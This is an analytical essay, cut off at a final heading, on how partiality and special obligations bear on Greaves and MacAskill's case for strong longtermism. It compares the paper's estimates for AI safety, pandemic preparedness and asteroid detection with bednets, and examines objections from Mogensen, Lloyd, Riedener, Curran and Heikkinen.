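# Partiality in Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism"

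## What the paper claims about value and about duty

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is the classic defence of this view. Their argument starts from the claim that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so an action that slightly improves the prospects of the whole future could do more good than one that helps a great many people today.

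Most of us do not live by that reasoning. We care more about ourselves, our families and our friends than about strangers, and more about people alive now than about people who may live in a million years. Philosophers call this partiality, which means giving more weight to some people because of their relation to oneself. Ordinary morality permits much of it and sometimes demands it. Most people would think a father was a bad one if he treated his daughter as just one of the world's children. So even if most of the value at stake lies in the far future, it is an open question whether anyone has a duty to act accordingly. Greaves and MacAskill recognise this, and they defend separate claims about value and duty.

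### Three versions of the paper

Greaves and MacAskill centre the 2019 version on Shivani, an imaginary philanthropist who has $10,000 and wants only to improve the world as much as she can. They claim that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is in a fairly small set of options whose effects on the very long run are best, and that short-run effects do little more than break ties. They assume there will be at least 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) future people, and let the "very long run" begin 100 or even 1,000 years from now.

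*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is a thorough rewrite of the 2019 version. *New Global Priorities Institute working papers* (Global Priorities Institute, 2021) lists the main changes as new definitions of both claims, more empirical detail on existential risk, a section on whether tiny chances of enormous payoffs should guide decisions, and another on how little we can know about the far future. The rewrite also replaces the "wide class" of decisions with "the most important decision situations facing agents today". Its main population estimate is a billion times the 2019 figure, and it adds a fallback estimate that is a tenth of the 2019 figure.

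In 2025 the paper became the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access Oxford University Press volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The chapter keeps the 2021 paper's structure and repeats passages from its discussion of unforeseen consequences word for word. Three other chapters in the volume critically discuss the claim about duty.

### The claim about value

Axiology is the part of ethics that ranks outcomes and prospects as better or worse. Axiological strong longtermism (ASL), as the 2021 paper defines it, has two clauses. In the most important decision situations facing agents today:

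(i) no option is near-best overall unless it is also near-best for the far future; and

(ii) any option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The first clause implies that a chooser can find the best options by considering the far future first. The second concerns where the value of those options comes from. Both clauses apply when a society or an individual is spending money on any cause they like, and when an individual is choosing a career.

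An option counts as near-best if it achieves a high enough proportion of the greatest benefit available, perhaps 90 percent, though the argument allows other thresholds. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a baseline in which the money or time is wasted. The far future is everything after some surprisingly distant date, which they put at about 100 years from the decision. Almost everyone a living person knows, or will ever know, therefore belongs mainly to the near future, including the people we are ordinarily partial to. If ASL is true, most of the good we can do lies in the far future.

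Both clauses judge options ex ante, by their prospects at the time of decision. A sky survey that finds no dangerous asteroid prevents no collision, but it may still have been well worth its cost given what people knew beforehand.

The argument for ASL uses an intermediate claim about what the paper calls the benefit ratio. The paper claims that the greatest far-future benefit one can secure without doing net harm in the near future is many times the greatest near-future benefit available. An appendix to the 2021 paper proves that ASL follows from this claim, with one qualification, and a small example shows how the proof works.

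Suppose the best anyone can do for the near future is worth 10 lives, and the best anyone can do for the far future without net near-term harm is worth 100, a ratio of 10. The best option overall is then worth at least 100, so an option that reaches 90 percent of the maximum is worth at least 90. At most 10 of that can come from the near future, so at least 80 must come from the far future. That is 80 percent of the best far-future benefit (clause i) and eight times the most that the near future could supply (clause ii). In general, if the ratio is *n* and an option falls short of the best overall by a fraction *ε*, it does at least (1 − *ε*)*n* − 1 times as much good in the far future as in the near future, and achieves at least a fraction 1 − *ε* − 1/*n* of the best far-future benefit.

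The qualification concerns clause (i). Some option might do so much for the far future, at the expense of people now, that 80 would no longer be near-best. The proof therefore excludes options that do net near-term harm, a restriction that Greaves and MacAskill consider innocuous. But "harm" here means leaving the near future worse off than if the money had been wasted. Moving a malaria budget into asteroid detection harms nobody in this sense, even though some people who would have slept under a net will die. This is a reasonable definition for a calculation about value, but it doesn't settle whether the people who lose the nets have a complaint.

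### The numbers

To estimate the ratio, the 2021 paper ranks prospects by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and equates value with the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Greaves and MacAskill argue that most of these simplifying assumptions can be relaxed, but they call it near-essential that future welfare counts for no less merely because it comes later.

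They then give three estimates of the expected number of future beings. The main one is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable estimate must be at least that high. It is so large because even a small chance of a gigantic civilisation dominates the average. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the solar system, with no chance of anything larger. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, is based on ten billion human lives per century for a million years, all on Earth, with no conscious machines.

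Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as their near-future benchmark. Based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they assume that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper bound on near-term good, though they admit that some more speculative project might beat it. The far-future figures below are also their 2021 assumptions and give the expected benefit of $100, measured in lives.

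| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion (10¹²) | 1 million (10⁶) | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The AI row concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 percent of those catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Multiplying the second figure by 10²⁴ gives a trillion lives for each $100.

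The pandemic row starts from a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next hundred years, which $250 billion of spending on health systems would cut by 1 percent. The asteroid row starts from a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hits Earth within a century, and a cost of at most $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids of that size. The paper assumes that such an impact would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this risk by 5 percent.

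On the main estimate, asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and AI safety all beat bednets by so much that a thousandfold error would not change the result. On the low estimate, all three still beat bednets, though asteroid detection does so by a factor of only 12. On the restricted estimate, bednets easily beat asteroid detection and narrowly beat pandemic preparedness, and only AI safety beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000.

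The AI figure therefore needs to be reliable, but it is the least well supported of the three. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it, and they rely on surveys of expert opinion and their own judgement. They also calculate the result on a sceptic's assumptions. If one accepts the restricted population estimate, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 percent, and thinks $1 billion would reduce that risk by only 0.001 percent in relative terms, then $100 saves only 0.001 lives. They find this combination unreasonable but concede that the issue is contentious. So for a reader who gives no credence to space settlement or conscious machines, the case for ASL from these examples rests on one informal estimate.

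The rows also differ in whose lives they count. The bednet row counts people who already exist or soon will, while the pandemic and asteroid rows count mostly additional people who will exist only if humanity survives. Adding up total welfare puts both groups on the same scale, but a view of duty that starts from what we owe to particular people may not treat them alike.

The argument also depends on how neglected long-term projects are. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's GDP already went to the best of these projects, and they answer, "We aren't sure." They claim only that the world is clearly spending far less than it should. When they wrote, they could find just one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. As spending grows, the best opportunities get funded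 first and the next $100 buys less, so the table has to be redone as budgets change.

The 2019 paper attributes the neglect of the far future partly to partiality. Most people and institutions care more about themselves and those they know than about future strangers, and they are also impatient. They have therefore already funded many of the best near-term projects and left long-term ones unfunded. An impartial donor like Shivani can expect to find unusually cost-effective projects for improving the far future, partly because so few others fund them. The claim about value thus depends to some extent on other people's partiality, and it would be weaker and might fail if everyone were a thoroughgoing longtermist. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney take up the related question of how far the view extends. They distinguish the minimal form that the standard arguments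 support from a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

### Why value does not settle duty

Deontic strong longtermism (DSL) is the matching claim about what we ought to do. In the same decision situations, (i) one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, and (ii) one ought to choose an option that does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Both this "ought" and the value claim are relative to what the chooser has reason to believe at the time.

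A consequentialist, who thinks we ought always to do whatever has the best consequences, needs little further argument to get from ASL to DSL. The same is true of Shivani, whatever the truth about morality, because she has already decided to do as much good as possible and only needs to find out how. Few people have that as their only aim. And on most non-consequentialist views, an option can be the best one available without being the one a person must choose, which four ideas help to explain.

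A *special obligation* is a duty to particular people that arises from a relationship, a role or a promise. Suppose a mother has time to reach only one room of a burning house. Her own child is in one room, and two children she has never met are in another. Saving the two children would be impartially better, but most people think that she should save her own child, and that her child would have a grievance if she did not.

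A *prerogative* is a permission to favour one's own interests or attachments over the impartially best option. A man who spends his free Saturday practising the piano does nothing wrong, even though he would have done more good at a food bank. He may also waive the permission and go to the food bank. The mother, however, has a duty to her child, and she cannot cancel it by deciding to be generous to strangers. The difference matters because people with only a permission to favour their families would be free to sacrifice their families' interests for the far future, whereas a special obligation would take away that freedom.

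A *side-constraint* forbids treating people in certain ways, even to bring about a better outcome. The standard examples are constraints against killing and torture, but milder ones apply in ordinary life. A carer who looks after a rich man's accounts could take $4,000 that he would never miss and send it to a bednet charity, where on the paper's figures it would save about one life. Most people think it would be wrong for her to do so. The constraint does not depend on any fondness for her employer, so it is not a form of partiality, but like partiality it can make it wrong to bring about the best outcome.

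According to the *demandingness objection*, a moral theory must be mistaken if it requires more sacrifice than morality can reasonably ask. A nurse who already gives away a tenth of her salary could save another life with another $4,000, and one more with the $4,000 after that. If she ought always to do what is best, she must keep giving until she has little left for herself or her children. People who find this absurd usually conclude that she has a prerogative to stop well before that point, although they disagree about when she may stop.

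None of this counts against ASL. Someone can accept every figure in the table, agree that most of the good we can do lies in the far future, and still deny that she must give up her savings or her children's schooling for it. Greaves and MacAskill made the same point in 2019, when they wrote that the duty claim could be false even if the value claim is true, if morality lets people act from a personal point of view that gives near-term concerns extra weight. To get from the value claim to the duty claim, they need the further premise in their stakes-sensitivity argument that one ought to choose a near-best option when enough is at stake and only minor prerogatives stand in the way.

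## Giving more weight to people alive now

The comparison with bednets counts a life a million years from now the same as a life today. In footnote 21 of the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill grant that some plausible models of partiality give one's own contemporaries more moral weight than far-future people, but they add that even these models seem unlikely to discount the far future enough to undermine longtermism. They give no figure for the extra weight and cite a working paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen for the reasoning.

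*Longtermism and Its Limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports that some people reject strong longtermism because they think we have duties to our fellow citizens, even when fulfilling those duties leaves future generations worse off.

### Partiality and pure time preference

Economists often give future benefits less weight, for reasons that are easy to confuse. They commonly calculate the discount rate with a formula due to Frank Ramsey:

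*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how much we mind inequality in consumption between earlier and later people. If people in 2100 are richer than us, an extra dollar will do less for them, and the term *ηg* accounts for this. The other term, *δ*, is the rate of pure time preference. A positive *δ* means giving less weight to someone's well-being just because it comes later. In his work on climate change, the economist William Nordhaus set *δ* at 1.5 percent a year. Nicholas Stern used only 0.1 percent, to cover the chance that humanity goes extinct.

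Most moral philosophers think *δ* should be zero. Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time cannot lower her moral status, because it doesn't make her less deserving or her needs less pressing. In his 2019 working paper, *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen argues that this overlooks partiality. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status, or that strangers should put her first too. His reason for putting her first is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on his relationship to her.

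If pure time preference were correct, far-future well-being would count for less in an impartial ranking of outcomes, which would threaten ASL. Partiality does not change that ranking. Someone alive now and someone alive in a thousand years could agree about which outcome is better, and each could still have reason to favour their own contemporaries. So partiality mainly threatens DSL, even though footnote 21 appears in the paper's defence of ASL.

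### Discounting for kinship

Under ordinary morality, we may strongly favour the next generation, who are our children or our nieces and nephews. We may also favour our grandchildren, though less strongly, and so on down the generations. Mogensen calls this view discounting for kinship, and he leaves open how far kinship is biological. Time is only a proxy for kinship here, because later descendants are generally more distant relatives.

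Derek Parfit raised two objections to this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One was that special relations make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe: it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child. He also points out that large policies change who is born. In a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different climate policy, and on some accounts of harm the policy will then have harmed none of the people then alive.

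Parfit's other objection, which is more important for longtermism, is that we should never care less about a distant descendant than about a complete stranger alive today. We owe some concern to everyone, and kinship adds to it. The added concern can shrink to nothing over the generations, but the basic concern remains. A constant *δ* eventually breaks this rule. Mogensen accepts the rule and gives up the constant rate. The usual complaint about a falling rate is that it makes plans inconsistent, since one generation may adopt a policy that the next will foreseeably want to undo. Mogensen doesn't think this is irrational in a society, because its later members are different people with different loyalties.

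Parfit's rule limits discounting quite severely. At 1.5 percent a year, one of us counts for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now. Under the rule, one of us would then also have to count for as much as 1,710 unrelated people living today, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight of future people should plausibly never fall below 1/500 of ours. Footnote 21 relies on this reasoning. The figure is a judgement about how far we may favour our own over living strangers, and he doesn't derive it from anything more basic. He concludes that a large enough future population could still dominate our decisions, and that the present generation may have to make very great sacrifices for it.

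It is also hard to justify buying bednets by appeal to kinship. A donor in Norway may be no more closely related to a child in Malawi who needs a net than to a child born there in 500 years, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer the first. Mogensen avoids this problem by asking what humanity should do as a whole. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are all drowning, and the two women can save exactly two of them, but only by working together. Neither woman has any reason of partiality to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, the present generation as a whole may have reason to favour the next one, whose members are all its children.

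He calls this view global collectivism but leaves open who belongs to the "world community" and whether its reasons apply to individuals. The view therefore suits a climate treaty better than a lone philanthropist like Shivani. It doesn't remove the 1/500 floor either. If we discovered human beings on another planet, we would owe them some concern, and we shouldn't care less about our own descendants than about them.

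Kinship aside, people who live through the same period of history may also share a bond. Soldiers who fought in the same war, for example, feel solidarity even if they never met. Mogensen thinks this bond between contemporaries is too weak to affect the discount rate much. He also thinks that morality permits far more partiality between generations than it requires, so most of the discount would reflect a permission to put the near future first, and only a smaller part would reflect a duty to do so.

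Footnote 21 also cites *The Ethics of Existence* (2014), in which Setiya begins by asking what you should do if a doctor tells you that any child you conceive in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability, though one that people live with happily and without regretting their existence. You have no urgent reason to conceive now, and you will have the same number of children either way. The case bears on partiality because waiting would mean having a different child, and a parent can love the child she has in a way that she cannot love one she might have had. Contemporaries already exist, whereas who exists in the far future depends partly on what we do. But we can't work out from this case how much more weight existing people should get, and we need a number for the comparison with bednets.

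### How much partiality would be enough

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021) estimates that bednets save 0.025 lives per $100. Dividing the far-future benefit of $100 by 0.025 gives the factor by which we would have to favour people alive now before bednets became the better use of the money.

| Alternative to bednets | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
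|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁷ | 4,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 8 × 10⁹ | 8,000 | 0.8 |
| Further asteroid detection | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 12 | 0.0012 |

Where the factor is below 1, bednets are better even without partiality. If we favour contemporaries by 500 to 1, the most Mogensen finds plausible, AI safety is still better than bednets on all three population estimates. Pandemic preparedness is better than bednets on the main and low estimates, and asteroid detection only on the main one. So the footnote is correct given the paper's own figures.

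On the restricted estimate, however, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of only 8 after the discount, and the AI figure is an informal guess. If that guess is ten times too high, someone who favours people alive now by 500 to 1, and gives no credence to space settlement or conscious machines, should buy bednets.

On the other hand, the table omits the benefits of AI safety to people alive now. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now living, cutting its probability by one in a trillion saves an expected 0.008 present lives. That is about a third of what bednets achieve for the same $100, and giving more weight to people alive now does not discount it.

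### Why compounding is different

A large enough population can outweigh any fixed factor, but a discount that compounds every year is much harder to outweigh. Suppose total well-being per year stays constant forever and we discount it at 1 percent a year. The whole future is then worth 1/0.01 = 100 years at the present level. The share that comes after the first century is 1.01⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so everything after the first century is worth only about 59 percent as much as the first century.

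The restricted estimate for AI safety assumes ten billion lives per century, so discounting at 1 percent a year makes the entire future, including the next hundred years, worth about ten billion present lives instead of 10¹⁴. A one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk is then worth 0.01 lives, and bednets do more good. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails with even a modest rate of pure time preference.

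Much lower rates have the same effect over long enough periods. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of the 2025 Oxford volume, considers a discount of 0.01 percent a year, which would make our interests count for more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people living a million years from now.

Discounting for kinship cannot defeat the case for longtermism, because the discount stops at a floor. At 1 percent a year, the weight of future people reaches the floor of 1/500 after about 625 years and can fall no further. Nearly all of the million years in the restricted estimate come after that. A defender of partiality needs either a much lower floor or a reason for favouring contemporaries that doesn't work like a discount factor.

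### Does nearness in time strengthen duties?

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends what he calls Robust Temporalism, the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. Unlike Mogensen, he doesn't treat time as a stand-in for kinship, and he thinks we are sometimes required, not merely permitted, to save the smaller number of people because they are nearer in time.

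Lloyd's main case is about a woman trapped for life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can disarm only one. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked think she should save the 5,000.

Lloyd does not think this comes from a failure of imagination, which is how the economist Arthur Pigou explained people's neglect of their own future. He argues that both towns are full of strangers, and that we can stipulate that life will change very little in seventy years, so neither town should be harder to picture than the other. He also does not accept that nearness in time is as morally irrelevant as race or gender. Many philosophers think that being someone's relative or fellow citizen can strengthen a duty, and he argues that nearness in time could be another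 such relation.

Lloyd also draws on a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick. The median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. But 64 percent said a death next year and a death in a hundred years were equally bad. Lloyd answers that the second result is a judgement about value, while his own claim is about duty.

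Riedener has a good counterexample, in which the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years, without anyone noticing, and then carry on as before. The freeze surely doesn't weaken your reason today to buy your partner a present for a birthday "tomorrow". If so, nearness in time doesn't always strengthen duties. The bunker case is also a weaker test than it looks, because it is hard to ignore that seventy years is plenty of time for somebody to evacuate a town.

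Even if Lloyd is right, his examples support much less partiality than the case for bednets requires. Choosing the 5,000 requires favouring nearer people by a factor of only 1.2 or so, and the median answer in Frederick's survey implies a factor of 3.24. If that survey figure compounded every century, it would pass 4,000 after about seven centuries. But Lloyd argues that a plausible discount must level off above zero. Whether his view threatens longtermism depends on where it levels off, which we can't infer from intuitions about the next hundred years.

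### Authenticity, meaning and alienation

Riedener agrees that kinship discounts the future too little, and he thinks the same is true of gratitude, compensation and friendship. These give us reason to do more for some people than for strangers, but we already owe strangers a good deal, and a quadrillion strangers would outweigh almost anything. So he looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today.

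He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of things like friendship, achievement and virtue, which are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Philosophers call this an objective list theory. He also assumes that life in the far future will be radically different from ours. People then may have senses that we lack, and enjoy "schmusic", a performance in which magnets move around the audience.

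The first of his two reasons is authenticity. Riedener describes Leah, a Zen teacher who eventually admits to herself that meditation bores her and that she doesn't really understand the philosophy she teaches. Her life is inauthentic because she organises it around something whose value she doesn't appreciate. He thinks we would be in a similar position if we organised our lives around far-future people. We couldn't appreciate schmusic if we heard it, and we don't even know what their goods will be, so we could only try to bring about whatever turns out to be good for them.

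His second reason is meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, with great love and care. Imani's wonderful life seems to add much more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it reflects Djamila's character and choices. Someone who funds AI safety today and so helps bring about a wonderful life in a million years is much more like Egan, because countless other causes will have shaped that life, and the funder can neither foresee nor control them.

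Riedener thinks that at some point and in some contexts, these reasons give contemporaries priority however many future people are at stake. The natural objection is that far-future people are so numerous that they would outweigh contemporaries even if we counted each of them a hundred thousand times less. This assumes that we discount them by a fixed factor, which Riedener rejects. He gives the example of Kaya, an Eritrean politician devoted to improving her country's schools. If she let the far future settle every decision about her work, money and spare time, and treated everything else as a tie-breaker, she would be alienated from nearly everything she can value or directly affect. He thinks that morality can't demand such a life, and that it isn't the life she has most reason to live.

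Both of Riedener's assumptions are open to challenge. As he concedes, if pleasure is all that makes a life good, we can care authentically about people in a million years, because we know what pleasure is. The future may also be less alien than he assumes, since far-future people may still want company and safety, whatever form these take. Riedener replies that caring about art in general isn't enough, since there would be something inauthentic about promoting Schönberg if you found his music unnerving and only cared that it was art. That reply is less convincing for harms. Some of the AI risks that Greaves and MacAskill describe involve a permanent dictatorship, and we don't need to appreciate future people's art to see why living under one would be bad. The argument from meaning is stronger here, because even a future much like ours would owe very little to any one donor.

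Riedener's argument also applies to some decisions much more than others. He says we must weigh authenticity and meaning over a whole life, and that we should probably do far more for the far future than we do now. A person who gives $10,000 to AI safety and spends the rest of her time on her family and her work is hardly alienated from her life, so he gives her little reason to buy bednets instead. But a career takes up much of a life, so Kaya has a real case for staying in politics. Riedener also wants to conclude that the United States should help Ukraine for the sake of Ukrainians now, even if investing in AI safety would do more good. But a government doesn't have a life that could become inauthentic or meaningless, as Leah's or Kaya's could, so he would need a further argument that these reasons apply to public spending.

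## Whether very high stakes create a duty

To get from ASL to DSL, Greaves and MacAskill use the stakes-sensitivity argument, which they changed a good deal between versions. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill argued roughly as follows:

1. In the relevant decisions, the options that are best for the very long run are enormously better, impartially judged, than even the very best short-run options.
2. When the axiological stakes are very high, they tend to outweigh constraints and prerogatives, so one ought simply to do what is best.
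3. So one ought to prefer the options that are best for the long run.

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill put the moral principle first and make it much narrower:

1. If a great deal is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and any personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, then one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions facing agents today meet these conditions.
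3. So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

DSL follows from this conclusion together with ASL. From here on, "premise 1" means the 2021 principle.

The 2019 principle applies to constraints and prerogatives of every kind. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill allow that it may always be permissible to save your own child's life, however much good you could do instead, and that torture may always be wrong. They include this exception in their 2021 premise, whereas in 2019 they considered absolute limits only in reply to an objection, where they said that few people face such choices. The exception also helps them address a worry they raise in a footnote, that strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution made the world freer in the long run. They answer that a constraint this serious may be absolute or nearly so, and that France could have become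 a liberal democracy without the Terror.

The narrower premise is easier to accept but harder to apply, because we first have to separate serious constraints and prerogatives from minor ones. Greaves and MacAskill give examples of each but no test for telling them apart.

### The case for premise 1

Kant held that you shouldn't lie even if a friend's life depends on it. Most people think he was wrong, and Greaves and MacAskill take this to show that a plausible morality must be sensitive to the stakes. They also give the example of Britain during the Second World War, when people plausibly had a duty to live frugally, leave their families and risk their lives, which morality doesn't normally demand. High stakes are one explanation, though fairness may be another, since so many other people were making the same sacrifices.

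Thomas Nagel observed that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because governments' decisions have higher stakes, but acknowledge that Nagel emphasised a different explanation.

They also compare premise 1 to Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The two are less alike than they look. If a donor funds AI safety instead of bednets, some children will probably die whom the bednets would have saved, and that is surely a morally significant sacrifice. So she can accept Singer's principle and still not know which to fund. His principle is also about preventing bad things, whereas premise 1 covers any large gain in value, including from creating more happy people.

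A few philosophers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, would reject premise 1 because they don't think outcomes can be good or bad overall. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these philosophers must still explain why minor prerogatives give way in emergencies, and that their explanation will probably lead to similar conclusions.

### The man in the transmitter room

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen objects that "high stakes" in the 2019 principle is ambiguous. If it means that enough value is at stake to outweigh the constraints and prerogatives, the principle is true by definition, but we can't use it to find out whether the far future creates a duty. If it just means that a lot of value is at stake, Mogensen thinks the principle is false.

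His counterexample is T. M. Scanlon's Transmitter Room. Jones is stuck under electrical equipment at a television station and is getting painful shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him however many viewers there are. But if each viewer's enjoyment is worth something, we can make the total at stake as large as we like by adding viewers.

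We might reply that freeing Jones is also the better outcome, because no amount of football is worth an hour of agony. Mogensen answers that it is better to spare many people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his. It is better still to spare far more people a pain slightly milder than that, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each step is an improvement, then leaving Jones there is the better outcome when enough people would otherwise miss the match.

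The same chain doesn't show that we *ought* to leave him there. Even if you ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, it doesn't follow that you ought to do A rather than C. Mogensen borrows an example from Frances Kamm and Johann Frick. You ought to divert a train from five people onto one woman, killing her, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push a woman into the train's path to save them, leaving her with terrible injuries. But it doesn't follow that you ought to kill a woman by diverting the train rather than push her into its path, since she would survive the push with a life just worth living.

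Mogensen wrote before the 2021 revision, but the case is at least as damaging to the new premise. Leaving Jones there breaks no side-constraint, because failing to rescue someone from pain isn't the same as torturing him. The rescuer has no relevant prerogative either, since Jones may be a stranger to her and she may not care about football. Jones's own claim to be helped counts against leaving him, but premise 1 contains no exception for such claims. If there are enough viewers, the premise implies that she ought to let the match go on.

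If Greaves and MacAskill treated Jones's claim as a serious side-constraint, they would have to treat the claim of a child who will die without a bednet the same way, since it is at least as strong. Premise 2 would then be false in exactly the decisions they care about. They would do better to restrict premise 1 to cases where the individual benefits are large. A whole life in the far future is worth much more than an hour of football, so Transmitter Room would then be irrelevant, unless a tiny chance of a large benefit is only a small benefit.

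### Tiny chances for many people

Non-aggregationists, who think that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large benefit to one, have to decide how to count chances. In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which you can either save Alice for certain or hold a lottery among a million other people and save the winner. One person is saved either way. But ex ante, Alice stands to gain her life, while each of the others stands to gain only a one-in-a-million chance of theirs, so a non-aggregationist who judges ex ante will save Alice. Greaves and MacAskill concede that this kind of view tends to favour near-term projects. They think it is most plausible as a view about duty, in which case it threatens DSL but not ASL.

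Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a case closer to the choice that longtermists face. Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. Each person in the country has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a single AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. This saves 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, about 40 more than the treatment. But each person's chance of survival rises by only one in two million. If we compare claims one at a time, each patient's claim is far stronger, and Arthur must treat the ten.

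Many non-aggregationists hold a more moderate view, on which smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one if they are close enough to it in strength. Ten people facing paralysis, for example, might outweigh one facing death. Curran argues that this doesn't help the research. On her test, a smaller claim counts against a larger one only if you could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden yourself to spare someone else the larger one. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, he clearly ought to cross, even at a very small risk of being hit. So by her test, tiny risks of death don't count against the claim of someone who is very likely to die.

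Curran thinks that if each person's risk were independent, Arthur could appeal to the 50 people whom the research would save, whoever they turn out to be. But with a catastrophe, either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so the research cannot save exactly 50 people, and Arthur can be almost certain that it will save no one.

This objection is different from partiality. Arthur doesn't need to know the patients, and it doesn't matter that they are alive now. If he could reliably save ten people in the year 3000, perhaps by leaving money in trust, their claims would be just as strong.

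Greaves and MacAskill reply that non-aggregationism would excuse too much. A British recruit deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects. The same is true of someone deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce her carbon footprint. Yet people have a duty to act in at least some of these cases, and Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is how much is at stake in total.

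The examples count against anyone who thinks that tiny benefits never matter. But Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, points out that most non-aggregationists think small claims do matter unless they conflict with a much larger one. On this view, you may have a duty to vote, but not if you would have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill concede in footnote 34 that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that this may be a relevant difference.

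Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* has an example that suits Greaves and MacAskill's purposes better. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can pay either for engineering works that would protect them or for an expensive treatment for Donald, who will otherwise die. The works would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and it seems absurd that the government must treat Donald instead. But the claims have the same structure as in Arthur's case, and this time an identified person is left to die.

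Curran admits that this is hard for non-aggregationists to accept. She suggests that they assess whole programmes rather than single projects, since a government that prepares for many natural disasters can expect to save someone eventually. She doubts that this would justify work on far-future catastrophes, because we have so little control over the far future that we would need an impractical number of projects. Her doubt applies less clearly to near-term extinction risks. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of these that range from about 1 to 50 percent. If the risk were 10 percent and a worldwide effort halved it, everyone exposed to it would be 5 percentage points more likely to survive, which is not trivial. A non-aggregationist might then have to say that society ought to make the effort, but that no single donor ought to contribute to it.

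The answer also depends on how strict the non-aggregationist view is. On the strictest version, we should save one identified patient rather than vaccinate everyone else against a disease that would kill billions of them, as long as each person's own risk is small enough. Mogensen thinks nobody should take this seriously, and it is one reason why he doesn't consider aggregation the central issue. Heikkinen avoids this result by following Frick, who holds that the strongest individual claim is only part of what makes an act right. But he then has to assume that the far-future option isn't better by an overwhelming amount. AI safety does beat bednets by an overwhelming amount on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, but the factor is only 4,000 on their restricted estimate, and a moderate non-aggregationist could then still reasonably refuse to fund AI safety.

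Non-aggregationism does not clearly favour bednets either. Greaves and MacAskill note that it takes many hundreds of nets to save one life, so each recipient has only a small chance of being the one saved. A strict non-aggregationist should prefer to fund cash transfers to particular poor families, or treatment for particular patients. Still, nets give each recipient a far larger chance of being saved than AI safety spending does. On the 2021 figures, $4,000 spent on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in 25 billion, while the same money spent on nets saves about one life among several hundred people or more.

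### People who would not otherwise exist

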